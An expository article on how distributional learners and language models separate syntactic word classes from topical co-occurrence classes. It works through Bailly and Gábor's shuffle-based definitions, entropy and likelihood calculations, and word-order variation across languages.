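# Syntactic categories and contextual co-occurrence in language model generalisation

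## Word classes, likelihood and grammaticality

Linguists sort the words of a language into syntactic categories, such as noun and verb, according to the positions that the words can fill in a sentence. Words also fall into groups according to the company they keep: *cat*, *rat* and *eat* tend to turn up together, and so do *doctor*, *wound* and *heal*. A learner that has only text to go on finds evidence for both groupings, and they lead to different guesses about sentences the learner has never met. Four short strings of words show the difference:

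- *cats fear rats*: the order is right for English, and the words belong together.
- *cats rats fear*: the words belong together, but the order is wrong.
- *wounds eat theorems*: the order is right, but the words do not belong together.
- *wounds theorems eat*: the order is wrong and the words do not belong together.

(Strictly, *cats rats fear* could pass as a phrase meaning "cats that rats fear". It is not a sentence.)

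A string can therefore have the right word order without containing words that usually occur together, and vice versa. The two mixed cases come from Bailly and Gábor's *Emergence of Syntax Needs Minimal Supervision* (2020), a theoretical paper that uses a corpus of four sentences: *cats eat rats*, *rats fear cats*, *mathematicians prove theorems* and *doctors heal wounds*. None of the four strings in the list above occurs in that corpus, so a learner that accepts any of them must be extending some pattern. If the pattern is the template Noun Verb Noun, a sequence of word classes, the learner will accept *wounds eat theorems*. If the pattern is "three animal words", it will accept *cats rats fear*. Both patterns cover *cats fear rats*, so accepting that string doesn't show which pattern the learner has picked up.

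English speakers follow the template. The question is which pattern a distributional learner extends. A distributional learner is any human or machine, such as a language model, that works out word classes only from where words occur in its input.

### Language models, likelihood and entropy

A language model assigns a probability to every string of words. Most models do this by estimating how probable each word is given the words before it, and the most common kind of modern model learns by trying to predict the next word (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The probability of a whole sentence, its string probability, is the product of these word probabilities. In the miniature corpus, *cats* opens one sentence in four, *eat* always follows an opening *cats*, and *rats* always follows *cats eat*. A model that matched the corpus would give *cats eat rats* a probability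 of 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 1/4.

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the text it learns from. Maximising likelihood means adjusting the model's internal numbers until that probability is as high as the model's form allows. For example, if the text is *rats rats cats rats* and the model has a single adjustable number p, the chance that any given word is *rats*, then the model gives the text a probability of p³(1 − p). This is 0.063 at p = 1/2 and 0.073 at p = 9/10. The maximum, 0.105, is at p = 3/4, the share of *rats* in the text.

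This procedure makes no reference to grammar. A model that is free to memorise the miniature corpus does best by giving each of the four sentences probability 1/4 and every other string zero, so it rules out *cats fear rats* along with *wounds theorems eat*. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over five strings, the four it saw and one new one, the likelihood of the corpus drops from 1/256 to 1/625, whichever string is the fifth. Likelihood alone therefore does not favour either *wounds eat theorems* or *cats rats fear* over the other. Which one the model favours depends on its form, for instance on how many word classes it can use and which strings those classes force it to treat alike. Bailly and Gábor make the general point that the training objective serves to predict how people use language, and that separating grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones is no part of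 it.

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is before it occurs. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A source that produces the four corpus sentences equally often has an entropy of two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify the sentence. One can first ask whether it is about animals, and then whether it begins with *cats* (or, if it is not about animals, with *doctors*). If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy would fall to 1.75 bits, because a good guesser would ask about the most common sentence first and so need fewer questions on average.

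Likelihood is related to entropy through surprisal, which for a sentence is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The memorising model above has an average surprisal of 2 bits per sentence, while the model that keeps a fifth of its probability for a new string has an average of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Maximising likelihood is the same as minimising average surprisal, which in the long run cannot fall below the entropy of the source. Researchers often report surprisal as perplexity, which is two raised to the average number of bits per word. Lower perplexity means better prediction but, as Bailly and Gábor caution, not necessarily a better grasp of syntax.

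### Grouping words by their contexts

The idea of classifying words by their surroundings is older than language models. Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words in similar contexts tend to have related meanings, and J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." In a modern version, a program counts which words occur around each word of interest and groups words with similar counts.

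Much depends on which words count as "around" a target word. In a text with just two sentences, *the doctor heals the wound* and *the cat eats the rat*, a program could record the words immediately before and after each target, or only which other words occur in the same sentence (a bag of words).

| Word | Just before | Just after | Anywhere in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | the | heals | the, heals, wound |
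| wound | the | (end) | the, doctor, heals |
| heals | doctor | the | the, doctor, wound |
| cat | the | eats | the, eats, rat |
| rat | the | (end) | the, cat, eats |
| eats | cat | the | the, cat, rat |

Grouping words by position puts the nouns *doctor*, *wound*, *cat* and *rat* together because *the* comes just before each of them, and the verbs *heals* and *eats* together because *the* comes just after each of them. Grouping words by which others appear in the same sentence, regardless of position, puts *doctor*, *wound* and *heals* in a medical topic and *cat*, *rat* and *eats* in an animal topic. The word *the* provides nearly all the information in the positional columns but none in the last column, where it appears in every row. Shuffling the words within each sentence would change the positional columns but not the last one, and Bailly and Gábor base their formal definitions on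 this difference.

Large corpora show the same tendency. Much of the evidence concerns word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed for each word from the words around it, usually within a window of a set number of words on either side. An ordinary window does not record which side a word was on, but a one-word window includes little beyond the immediate grammatical surroundings. *Revisiting the Context Window for Cross-lingual Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that small windows capture functional similarity (words that do the same job) and large ones topical similarity. In *Rehabilitation of Count-based Models for Word Vector Representations* (2014), the nearest neighbours of Lake Baikal, meaning the terms with the most similar embeddings, are other lakes when the window is one word and words to do with Baikal itself when it is ten. Similarly, the nearest neighbours of *special-needs*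 are other two-part words under the narrow window and words about education under the wide one.

*The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings* (2016) compared embeddings trained on several kinds of context. On a benchmark of topical similarity, the widest window scored best, and scores fell as the window narrowed. On two benchmarks closer to functional similarity, the best embeddings came from contexts defined by grammatical links between words instead of distance.

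A class such as "other lakes" is much narrower than "noun", however. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) lists colours, names of schools and verbs of movement as typical groups produced by grammatical contexts, and the words in each group are related in meaning as well as sharing a grammatical role. Words that can replace one another in actual sentences usually have similar meanings, because people fill each slot with words that make sense there. Positional contexts tend to group words by part of speech, but the match is imperfect. In *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) sorted words into classes to improve next-word prediction, and obtained classes with either a syntactic or a semantic flavour, depending on the statistics they used.

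### Word classes from speech around children

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers disputed whether positional contexts carry enough information to be useful to a child. Redington, Chater and Finch (1998), in *Distributional Information*, tested this on over 2.5 million words of adult speech from CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations recorded largely in North American homes. For each of the 1,000 most frequent words, they counted how often each of the 150 most frequent words appeared one place before it, two places before, one place after and two places after. In *the cow jumped over the moon*, for example, *jumped* gains a count for *cow* one place before, *the* two places before, *over* one place after and *the* two places after. This gave each target word 600 counts. A clustering program then merged words with similar counts, step by step, into larger groups.

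At the level of merging that the researchers judged best, twelve clusters of ten words or more held 910 of the 1,000 words, and the researchers could label these clusters as nouns, verbs, prepositions, adjectives and so on. They checked the clusters against the categories in a lexical database. Of all the pairs of words that shared a cluster, 72% also shared a category, against 27% for randomly filled clusters of the same sizes. Of all the pairs that shared a category, 47% shared a cluster, against 17% at random. Nouns did best, scoring 90% on the first measure. Conjunctions scored only 6%, probably because almost anything can stand next to *and*.

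The position just before the target word was the most informative, and positions more than two words away added almost nothing. When the researchers recorded only whether two words had ever occurred together, rather than how often, the advantage over chance nearly vanished. It also nearly vanished with a sample of 100,000 words, whereas a million words gave results close to those from the full corpus. The researchers estimated that a child hears at least 1.5 million words a year, counting only one hour of play a day.

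These scores are an upper bound on what the method extracts, since the researchers picked the level of merging by hand. The method also gives each word a single class, even though many English words are both nouns and verbs. Clark (2001), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, later presented an algorithm that handles ambiguous and rare words. The clusters partly reflected meaning as well as grammar, with food words grouped together inside the noun cluster, and colours and numbers forming similar groups among the adjectives. The Lake Baikal effect therefore also appears with strictly positional contexts.

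The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 1984 that learning word classes from co-occurrence would lead to false generalisations. A child who heard *John eats meat*, *John eats slowly* and *the meat is good* might conclude that *the slowly is good* is English. Redington and colleagues replied that this objection applies to a learner that generalises from single examples, whereas their method counts thousands. The reply seems right, but it leaves open whether a learner that avoids *the slowly* would also recognise that *wounds eat theorems* is grammatical.

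### Grammatical and acceptable

That last judgement is the one that the linguist Noam Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, made famous with a stranger sentence:

- *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.*
- *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.*

Both sentences are nonsense, yet any English speaker recognises the first as grammatical, meaning that it follows the rules of the language, and the second as ungrammatical. Chomsky noted that speakers also read the first with normal sentence intonation and the second as a list of unrelated words, and that they remember the first more easily. He concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "meaningful", since the sentences are equally meaningless. It also cannot mean "statistically likely", since presumably neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English discourse.

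Chomsky supported his claim that probability has no bearing on grammar with the example *I saw a fragile*. A speaker may never have met *whale* or *of* after these words, yet knows at once that only *whale* can follow. The argument assumes that a statistical model must treat all unseen strings as equally unlikely, which Pereira later disputed in *Formal grammar and information theory*. A model that puts *whale* in a class with words it has seen after *fragile* can treat *whale* and *of* differently.

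Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) introduced terms that linguists still use to discuss the matter. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance is the use of it, which is also affected by memory limits, distraction, changes of plan and mistakes. Grammaticality belongs to competence, while acceptability, the degree to which a sentence strikes a speaker as natural and easy to understand, belongs to performance. A sentence can therefore be grammatical but not very acceptable. One of Chomsky's examples is *I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up*. The rules of English allow it, but listeners have to keep *called* in mind until they hear *up*, so they find *called up the man* more natural.

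People can only judge how acceptable a sentence is, and plausibility affects those judgements as well as grammar. A speaker who gives *wounds eat theorems* a low rating may be objecting to the idea of a wound eating something rather than to the grammar. Conversely, *cats rats fear* is ungrammatical as a sentence but contextually acceptable, meaning that its words normally occur together, whatever their order.

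A corpus records performance, which is shaped by syntax but also by what people want to talk about and what they assume their listeners know. A model that maximises likelihood gains from capturing all of these influences. Some critics have therefore dismissed language models as models of usage that reveal nothing about competence. Millière argues that this dismissal is premature because experiments that control what a model learns from, and intervene on its inner workings, can still test hypotheses about competence.

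Controlling the test sentences is just as important, because people mostly say things that are both grammatical and sensible. Bailly and Gábor cite a worry that when a model correctly favours *bark* over *barks* in a sentence that opens with *dogs*, it may be using either a rule about plural subjects or information about what typically barks. Both give the same answer on ordinary sentences. They differ on strings like *wounds eat theorems*, which puts an unfamiliar combination of words in the right order, and *cats rats fear*, which puts a familiar combination in the wrong order.

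## Defining contextual and syntactic classes by shuffling word order

Shuffling the words within each sentence removes their order but preserves which words occur together, so any pattern that remains does not depend on word order.

Researchers who train language models shuffle word order to remove the syntax from English text. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) shuffles the words within training sentences, which preserves sentence-level co-occurrence. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) also does the opposite, replacing the words that normally accompany a verb with others of the same kind. The shuffle turns a sentence about eating supper into *can when cooked eat it's your you supper*, and the replacement turns it into *you can eat your one when it's built*. Bailly and Gábor instead use the shuffle to define classes of words, and try their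 definitions out on a miniature corpus (*cats eat rats*, *rats fear cats*, *mathematicians prove theorems*, *doctors heal wounds*).

### Classes that survive the shuffle

The corpus has ten different words, which could form 1,000 three-word strings. The language L contains four of them. The shuffled language S(L) contains each of the four sentences in all six possible orders, which makes 24 strings. *Rats cats eat* is in S(L), but *cats eat theorems* is not, because no sentence contains those three words. Proximity reduces the 1,000 strings to 24, and order reduces the 24 to 4. Both reductions depend only on which words are involved, so Bailly and Gábor reason that word classes should be able to capture each one.

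A partition π assigns every word to a class. Replacing each word of a sentence by its class gives a template, and π(L) is the set of templates that π produces from L. At one extreme, every word has its own class and the templates are the sentences themselves. At the other, all words share one class, so every three-word sentence has the same template and the partition carries no information.

A partition is contextual if π(L) = π(S(L)), meaning that shuffling the words within sentences neither adds nor removes a template. The partition into Animals (*cats*, *eat*, *rats*, *fear*), Science (*mathematicians*, *prove*, *theorems*) and Medicine (*doctors*, *heal*, *wounds*) is contextual because its templates are Animals Animals Animals, Science Science Science and Medicine Medicine Medicine, which shuffling leaves unchanged.

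It also cannot be made any finer. If *rats* had a class of its own, that class would come last in *cats eat rats* and first in *rats fear cats*. Shuffling would also put it in the middle, but no sentence in L has that template. Any other split of the three topics also fails, because each topic has at most two sentences, which is too few to supply all the orders.

The definition does not refer to meaning, however, and a few contextual partitions of this corpus are unrelated to topics. One puts *rats* and *prove* in class B and the other eight words in class A. The four sentences become AAB, BAA, ABA and AAA. Since B already occurs once in each position, shuffling produces no new class sequences. This is a coincidence of a tiny corpus, but similar coincidences matter later.

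### Independence and the syntactic partition

Two partitions are independent if, for any template from one and any template from the other, at least one string of words fits both. Knowing a sentence's template under one partition then rules out no template under the other. A partition is syntactic if it is independent of every contextual partition. Bailly and Gábor use this definition to formalise Chomsky's view that the rules of syntax make no reference to meaning.

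One candidate classification divides the vocabulary into nouns and verbs. The other has four classes: verbs, nouns that occur only as subjects (*mathematicians*, *doctors*), nouns that occur only as objects (*theorems*, *wounds*), and nouns that occur as both (*cats*, *rats*).

| Sentence | Topic | Two classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cats eat rats* | Animals | Noun Verb Noun | Both Verb Both |
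| *rats fear cats* | Animals | Noun Verb Noun | Both Verb Both |
| *mathematicians prove theorems* | Science | Noun Verb Noun | Subject Verb Object |
| *doctors heal wounds* | Medicine | Noun Verb Noun | Subject Verb Object |

The partition into Noun and Verb passes because the corpus contains Noun Verb Noun sentences on all three topics. The four-class partition is not syntactic, although it describes the corpus more closely and someone sorting the words by the positions they fill might well prefer it. Its class Both contains only the animal words *cats* and *rats*, so the template Both Verb Both carries information about the topic, since no string with that template is about science.

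Rejecting the four-class partition makes *wounds eat theorems* well formed. *Wounds* occurs once in the corpus, as an object, so the four-class partition gives the string the template Object Verb Object, which no corpus sentence has. With the classes Noun and Verb, the string's template is Noun Verb Noun, as it is for every sentence in the corpus.

Counting strings shows how far each partition generalises. Of the 1,000 possible three-word strings, 144 fit the template Noun Verb Noun (6 × 4 × 6), whereas the four-class partition would admit only 32. The topics admit 118, since a string can be any three animal words (4 × 4 × 4), any three science words or any three medical words. Only 16 strings fit both the template and a topic. These include the four corpus sentences as well as *cats fear rats* and *theorems prove mathematicians*. Another 102 fit only a topic, such as *cats rats fear*, and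 128 fit only the template, such as *wounds eat theorems*.

Earlier methods separated the two kinds of class by distance. Besides building classes from adjacent words, Brown and colleagues built others from words that occur within about 500 words of each other, excluding the closest neighbours. This produced groups such as *attorney*, *counsel*, *trial*, *court* and *judge*. Word order plays no part in these groups because nearness is symmetrical. *Integrating Topics and Syntax*, by Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues, put both kinds of class into one model. One component tracks the few preceding words, the other tracks the whole document, and each word in the text comes from one or the other. The model assigned most nouns to topics. On machine learning papers, however, it assigned *model*, *algorithm* and *network* to syntactic classes, because these papers use them whatever their subject.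 Bailly and Gábor's scheme instead gives every word a class in both partitions, so *wounds* is classed both as a medical word and as a noun.

### Adding probabilities

In the probabilistic version, each string has a probability instead of simply being in the language or not. Each of the four sentences has probability 1/4 under L. The probability of a string in S(L) is the average probability of all its reorderings under L, so each of the 24 shuffled strings has probability 1/24.

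Words may now also belong to several classes at once, in fixed proportions. This makes room for ambiguous words such as *fear*, which can be a noun. If a partition splits *fear* evenly between Noun and Verb, then *rats fear cats* counts half as Noun Verb Noun and half as Noun Noun Noun. In general, the probability of a template is

p(c₁ … cₙ) = Σ p(u₁ … uₙ) × π(c₁|u₁) × … × π(cₙ|uₙ)

where the sum runs over all strings of words u₁ … uₙ, and π(c|u) is the share of word u that belongs to class c. With *fear* split in this way, Noun Verb Noun has a probability of 7/8 in the four-sentence corpus and Noun Noun Noun has 1/8.

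The definitions extend to probabilities by replacing equal sets with equal probabilities. A partition is contextual if every template has the same probability in L as in S(L). The topic partition is contextual because Animals has probability 1/2 and Science and Medicine have 1/4 each, both before and after shuffling. Two partitions are independent if, for every pair of templates, one from each partition, the probability that a sentence has both is the product of their separate probabilities. The four-class partition is not independent of the topics by this definition either. The template Both Verb Both has probability 1/2 and Science has probability 1/4, so independence would require them to occur together with probability 1/8, but they never do.

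Statistical independence is harder to satisfy than the first version, which required only a compatible string, even one that never occurs. Independence also makes sense only among sentences of the same length. Shuffling preserves length, so even the partition with a single class reveals a sentence's length, and no other partition could be independent of it in a corpus of mixed lengths. Bailly and Gábor use only strings of one length when they later measure information in a partition.

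### What the result depends on

The probabilistic version shows why this corpus yields the classes Noun and Verb. Suppose each word has just one class. Science contains only one sentence, so the topic Science determines the template. Independence requires the template to have the same probabilities whatever the topic, so all four sentences must share that template. Words in the same position must therefore share a class. *Cats* and *rats* each come first in one sentence and third in another, so the first and third positions must have the same class. That leaves Noun and Verb, and no finer partition is syntactic.

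Now delete *rats fear cats*. The three remaining sentences have no word in common, and no word occurs in two positions. The argument still puts all the first words together, all the second words together and all the third words together, but nothing merges the first class with the third. The finest syntactic partition becomes Subject, Verb and Object:

- Subject: *cats*, *mathematicians*, *doctors*
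- Verb: *eat*, *prove*, *heal*
- Object: *rats*, *theorems*, *wounds*

*Wounds eat theorems* is now Object Verb Object, so it is ill formed, as is *rats eat cats*. The learner still accepts *mathematicians eat wounds*. The category Noun therefore depends on one pair of words that swap places, and so does the judgement that Bailly and Gábor set out to explain. A single noun on both sides of the verb would have been enough, and many nouns occur on both sides in ordinary English text. A strength of the definition is that it extends this evidence to words like *wounds*, which the learner has seen only as objects, but it can do so because the corpus happens to contain that evidence.

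The example is also an easy case, because a partition that gives every sentence the same template is independent of any other partition. A template that never varies carries no information about the topic, so Noun and Verb pass automatically. A harder case needs at least two templates. If the corpus also contains *cats sleep peacefully*, the classes Noun, Verb and Adverb give the template Noun Verb Adverb only in a sentence about animals, so this partition fails. By the same argument as before, all five sentences must share one template. *Peacefully* comes third, like *theorems*, so it joins the nouns, and *peacefully eat wounds* becomes well formed. Under strict independence, adverbs could form a separate class only if sentences with adverbs were equally common in every topic.

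Ambiguous words also cause problems for the strict definitions. Bailly and Gábor add *doctors heal fear* to show that these definitions don't work for real text. *Fear* now links the medical words to the animal words, so those two topics merge. Science remains separate and still has only one sentence, so all sentences must again share one template. Since *fear* comes second in one sentence and third in another, verbs and nouns must share a class, which then contains every word. Splitting *fear* between Noun and Verb doesn't restore strict independence either, because the science sentence never uses the extra templates this creates.

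Even adding *the* before every noun causes trouble, because every sentence then begins with *the*, as in *the cats eat the rats*. A partition survives shuffling only if every class can come first, and here only the class of *the* does. All words must therefore share that class, so the partition into topics is no longer contextual. Since the only contextual partition left is uninformative, every partition is independent of it and counts as syntactic, including the one that gives each word its own class. That finest partition allows only the sentences in the corpus, so it excludes *the wounds eat the theorems*.

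The probabilistic definition avoids this problem because it also admits contextual partitions that split words between classes. One of these puts *mathematicians* in class A and *doctors* in class B, and divides every other word evenly between the two. All its templates are equally likely, whether or not the words are shuffled, so it is contextual. Another partition can be independent of it only if the sentence about mathematicians and the sentence about doctors have the same template. With enough partitions of this sort, all the sentences must share a template, which recovers the classes Noun and Verb, with a third class for *the*. However, these partitions have nothing to do with topics, which the contextual classes were supposed to capture.

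The definitions are too strict for real corpora, so Bailly and Gábor propose relaxed criteria that allow a partition to be nearly contextual or nearly independent.

### Number agreement

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in *dog barks* and *dogs bark* (leaving out articles), and this is clearly a rule of grammar. Suppose a language consists of just these two sentences, with *dog* and *barks* in a class Singular and *dogs* and *bark* in a class Plural. The templates are Singular Singular and Plural Plural, and shuffling changes neither. Yet this means that the partition by number is contextual under the definition, just like the partition into Animals, Science and Medicine.

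A syntactic partition must then be independent of number, so the two sentences must share a template. The finest partition that allows this is Noun and Verb, and its template accepts *dog bark*. Agreement in two-word sentences depends only on which words occur together, and shuffling preserves this. Bailly and Gábor describe contextual information as anything unrelated to sentence structure, but here their formal test classifies agreement as contextual even though it is part of sentence structure.

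Longer sentences help, because a verb agrees with its subject and ignores its object. Let any of *dog*, *dogs*, *cat* and *cats* be the subject or object of *chases* or *chase*, and let all 16 grammatical sentences be equally common. *Dog chases cats* has the template Singular Singular Plural. Shuffling also produces Plural Singular Singular, the template of *dogs chases cat*, which is not in the language. The partition by number no longer survives the shuffle, so it is not contextual. (If objects always had the same number as subjects, it still would be.)

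Number is neither contextual nor syntactic in this language. It is not syntactic because it depends on another contextual partition, which puts *dog*, *dogs* and *chases* in class A and *cat*, *cats* and *chase* in class B. The class of the first word depends on which animal is the subject, the class of the second on whether the subject is singular, and the class of the third on which animal is the object. These vary independently, so all eight templates are equally likely and shuffling does not change their distribution. The partition is therefore contextual by accident, like the one with *rats* and *prove*. But number is not independent of it, since a singular subject always takes *chases*, which is in class A. The finest syntactic partition is still Noun and Verb, which accepts *dog chase cats*.

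This accidental partition is arguably useless, since its eight equally likely templates predict nothing. Such accidents matter less under the relaxed criteria, which weight partitions by how much information they carry. The two-word case is more serious because the partition by number is predictive there, as the form of the noun determines the form of the verb.

### Free word order and rich morphology

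All of this concerns English, which relies heavily on word order to show who does what to whom. Many languages mark these roles on the words themselves. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, give the Czech example *Robot maluje kočku*, "The robot paints the cat". The ending of *kočku* marks the cat as the object, so the three words can appear in any order with the same core meaning, though the emphasis changes.

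Suppose a corpus contained these six orders equally often. Shuffling would leave it unchanged, so every partition would be contextual, even the one that gives each word its own class. A syntactic partition must be independent of that one, so it would have to give all six orders the same template. Only the single-class partition does this. Under this definition, a language with completely free word order therefore has no syntax, even though it has plenty of grammar.

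Real languages of this kind usually prefer some orders to others, so the probabilistic version would find something, though it might not be syntax. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) notes that in languages such as Finnish and Turkish, order mainly conveys pragmatic information, such as the topic or focus of a sentence. Bailly and Gábor count pragmatics as contextual information, yet a partition that captured this kind of order would fail their contextual test. The formal test can therefore misclassify information in both directions, counting agreement in short English sentences as contextual and emphasis in Finnish as non-contextual.

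Such languages are not rare. *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, Dryer's chapter in the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), lists 189 languages with no dominant order, about one in seven of the total. The usual order is subject, object, verb in 564 others, and subject, verb, object, as in English, in 488. The count of 189 understates how common flexible order is, because WALS lists a flexible language under its dominant order if it has one. Russian, for example, is grouped with English. Nunggubuyu, a language of northern Australia, is at the flexible extreme, with all or most orders both possible and common.

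Languages also differ in how much information their word order carries, which shuffling can measure. Koplenig, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *The statistical trade-off between word order and word structure*, used a compression algorithm to estimate the entropy of Bible translations in almost 1,200 languages. They shuffled the words within each verse and measured how much the entropy rose. In a separate version, they kept the order but replaced each word with a random string of letters of the same length, which hides regular parts of words such as the English past-tense ending *-ed*. Languages whose entropy rose more from shuffling tended to show a smaller rise from this masking, with a rank correlation of −0.71 or stronger in each of six New Testament books. Mandarin and Vietnamese rely on word order, Inupiatun and Quechua rely on word structure, and English and German lie in between. Old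 English relied much more on word structure than modern English does.

The rise in entropy is at best a rough guide to how free a language's word order is. In *Measuring Word-Order Flexibility Without Syntactic Annotations*, Poelman, Tatariya and colleagues (2026) computed a similar figure by shuffling 1,000 sentences in each of 33 languages. It correlated only weakly with linguists' ratings of flexibility and with measures based on grammatically annotated text, perhaps partly because the samples were small. They got better results by measuring how evenly the two possible orders of each pair of words occur, giving much more weight to words that are close together. This measure had a correlation of 0.53 with the linguists' ratings. When they gave distant pairs equal weight, most of its correlations with the other measures turned negative. Grammatical order seems to be largely local, but a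 full shuffle does not distinguish between swapping neighbouring words and moving a word across the sentence.

Bailly and Gábor suggest treating affixes (parts added to words, such as the English *-s*) as separate vocabulary items in languages with rich morphology, which pack grammatical information into word forms. They expect this to work best for agglutinating languages, which string together affixes that each have a single function.

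English agreement shows what the proposal could achieve. If the endings are cut off, *dog barks* and *dogs bark* become *dog bark -s* and *dog -s bark*. *Dog* is now the same unit in both, so the vocabulary can no longer be sorted into singular and plural words. Agreement becomes a rule about order, in which one *-s* follows either the noun or the verb. With classes for nouns, verbs and *-s*, the templates are Noun Verb *-s* and Noun *-s* Verb, and the ungrammatical *dog bark* and *dog -s bark -s* fit neither.

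This gain comes with a problem, because *-s* behaves much like *the*. It appears in sentences on every topic and never comes first, so it too stops the partition into topics from surviving a shuffle. Shuffling also disrupts sentences more than before, because it now separates the parts of words as well as reordering the words. Mayer Martins and colleagues measured this effect by training small language models on shuffled versions of ten European languages. They shuffled either whole words or subwords, the pieces into which language models divide text. Shuffling subwords raised surprisal more, most of all in languages such as Czech and Finnish that tend to have more subwords per word. Subwords need not be real affixes. A program might split *maluje*, "paints", into *ma* and *luje*.

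Comparing L with S(L) at the level of affixes would therefore count the order of parts within words as syntax, along with the order of words. Poelman and colleagues suggest applying their measure at several levels to see how much a language's apparent flexibility depends on the choice of unit. Words in some languages are also harder to divide. In *kočku*, a single ending marks case, number and gender, and Bailly and Gábor concede that non-agglutinating morphology will require more linguistic work.

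## When maximum likelihood prefers the contextual classes

Bailly and Gábor base their relaxed criteria on how much information a partition carries. For a simple kind of language model, maximising likelihood amounts to maximising this quantity, so it shows when such a model will sort words by topic and when by grammatical role.

### Measuring the information in a partition

The measure needs a baseline in which words occur independently of one another. For a language L whose sentences all have n words, U(L) is the language whose sentences consist of n words drawn independently, each with the same frequency as in L. In the four-sentence corpus, *cats* and *rats* each occur twice among the twelve words, and the other eight words occur once each. *Cats cats cats* therefore has a probability of 1/216 in U(L), although it never occurs in L.

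A partition P, with its mapping π from words to classes, turns both languages into sets of templates. The information in P is the difference between their entropies:

I(P) = H(π(U(L))) − H(π(L))

I(P) is the number of bits by which the templates of real sentences are more predictable than the templates of random words. It is zero when all words share a single class. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) applies the same subtraction to whole texts, comparing the entropy of a text with the entropy of its words in random order.

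Bailly and Gábor show that the shuffled language S(L) lies between the other two, with H(π(U(L))) ≥ H(π(S(L))) ≥ H(π(L)). The information therefore divides into two parts, neither of them negative:

- company: H(π(U(L))) − H(π(S(L)))
- order: H(π(S(L))) − H(π(L))

A partition is contextual exactly when its order part is zero.

### Why maximising likelihood maximises I(P)

A model can produce a sentence by drawing a template of word classes and then filling each place with a word from the required class, chosen independently of the other words. With the classes Noun and Verb, for example, it might draw the template Noun Verb Noun and then choose two nouns and a verb.

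The model has one set of probabilities for templates and another for the words within each class. The likelihood is highest when both sets match the frequencies in the corpus, just as a model of *rats rats cats rats* does best by giving *rats* a probability of 3/4. The average log-probability of a sentence then has two components:

- The templates contribute −H(π(L)), by the definition of entropy.
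- A word w in class c has probability p(w)/p(c) within its class. Averaged over the corpus, log p(w) is −H(W), the negative entropy of a single word, and log p(c) is −H(C), the negative entropy of a single class. Each of the n words therefore contributes H(C) − H(W).

The total is nH(C) − H(π(L)) − nH(W). The classes in U(L) are independent, so the entropy of its templates is nH(C), and the first two terms are I(P):

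best log-likelihood per sentence = I(P) − nH(W)

The term nH(W) is the same for every partition. Choosing the classes that maximise likelihood therefore means choosing the ones that maximise I(P), which counts a bit of company and a bit of order equally. No term favours order. (If words can be split between classes, I(P) − nH(W) is a lower bound on the best log-likelihood instead of its exact value.)

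### The four sentences in bits

In the four-sentence corpus, a single word has an entropy of 3.252 bits, so three independent words have 9.755 bits. S(L) has 24 equally likely strings, which gives log₂ 24 = 4.585 bits, and L has four equally likely sentences, which gives 2 bits. If every word has its own class, co-occurrence therefore accounts for 9.755 − 4.585 = 5.170 bits and word order for 4.585 − 2 = 2.585 bits. The word-order figure equals log₂ 6 because each sentence has six possible orders.

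Knowing which words occur together is worth twice as much here as knowing their order, but a coarse partition can capture only some of either. The topics Animals, Science and Medicine make up 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the words, which gives 1.5 bits per word and 4.5 bits for three independent words. The topic templates in L have an entropy of 1.5 bits, since only the sentence's topic is uncertain, so the topics have I = 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. Nouns make up 2/3 of the words and verbs 1/3, which gives 0.918 bits per word and 2.755 for three. Every sentence has the same template of nouns and verbs, so the template entropy is zero and I = 2.755.

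The corpus is about twice as likely under the topic classes as under nouns and verbs, a difference of about a quarter of a bit per sentence. The model with topic classes gives each of the four sentences a probability of 1/108. For *cats eat rats*, this is the product of 1/2 for the topic and 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for the words. The model with nouns and verbs gives 1/64 to each animal sentence and 1/256 to each of the other two.

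The two models give opposite results on the strings that separate syntax from context. The topic model gives *cats rats fear* a probability of 1/108, the same as *cats eat rats*, and gives *wounds eat theorems* zero. The noun and verb model gives *wounds eat theorems* 1/256 and *cats rats fear* zero. In this comparison, maximum likelihood favours the topic model, even though it allows the ungrammatical string and rules out the grammatical one.

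### The effect of the number of classes

The comparison is uneven because there are three topics and only two parts of speech. The table compares several partitions of the same corpus.

| Partition | Classes | Company (bits) | Order (bits) | I(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, everything else | 2 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |
| Noun, Verb | 2 | 1.170 | 1.585 | 2.755 |
| Animals, Science, Medicine | 3 | 3.000 | 0 | 3.000 |
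| Subject-like, Verb, Object-like | 3 | 2.170 | 1.774 | 3.944 |
| Noun and Verb within each topic | 6 | 4.170 | 1.585 | 5.755 |
| Every word separate | 10 | 5.170 | 2.585 | 7.755 |

(Noun and Verb have a company part because every sentence contains exactly two nouns and one verb, and shuffling preserves this.)

With two classes, Noun and Verb clearly do best. The best split by topic, which separates the animal words from the rest, reaches only 2 bits. Three words in two classes can provide at most 3 bits, and any partition that gives even one of the four sentences a different template loses at least 0.811 bits. Only Noun and Verb give all four sentences the same template while still distinguishing any words.

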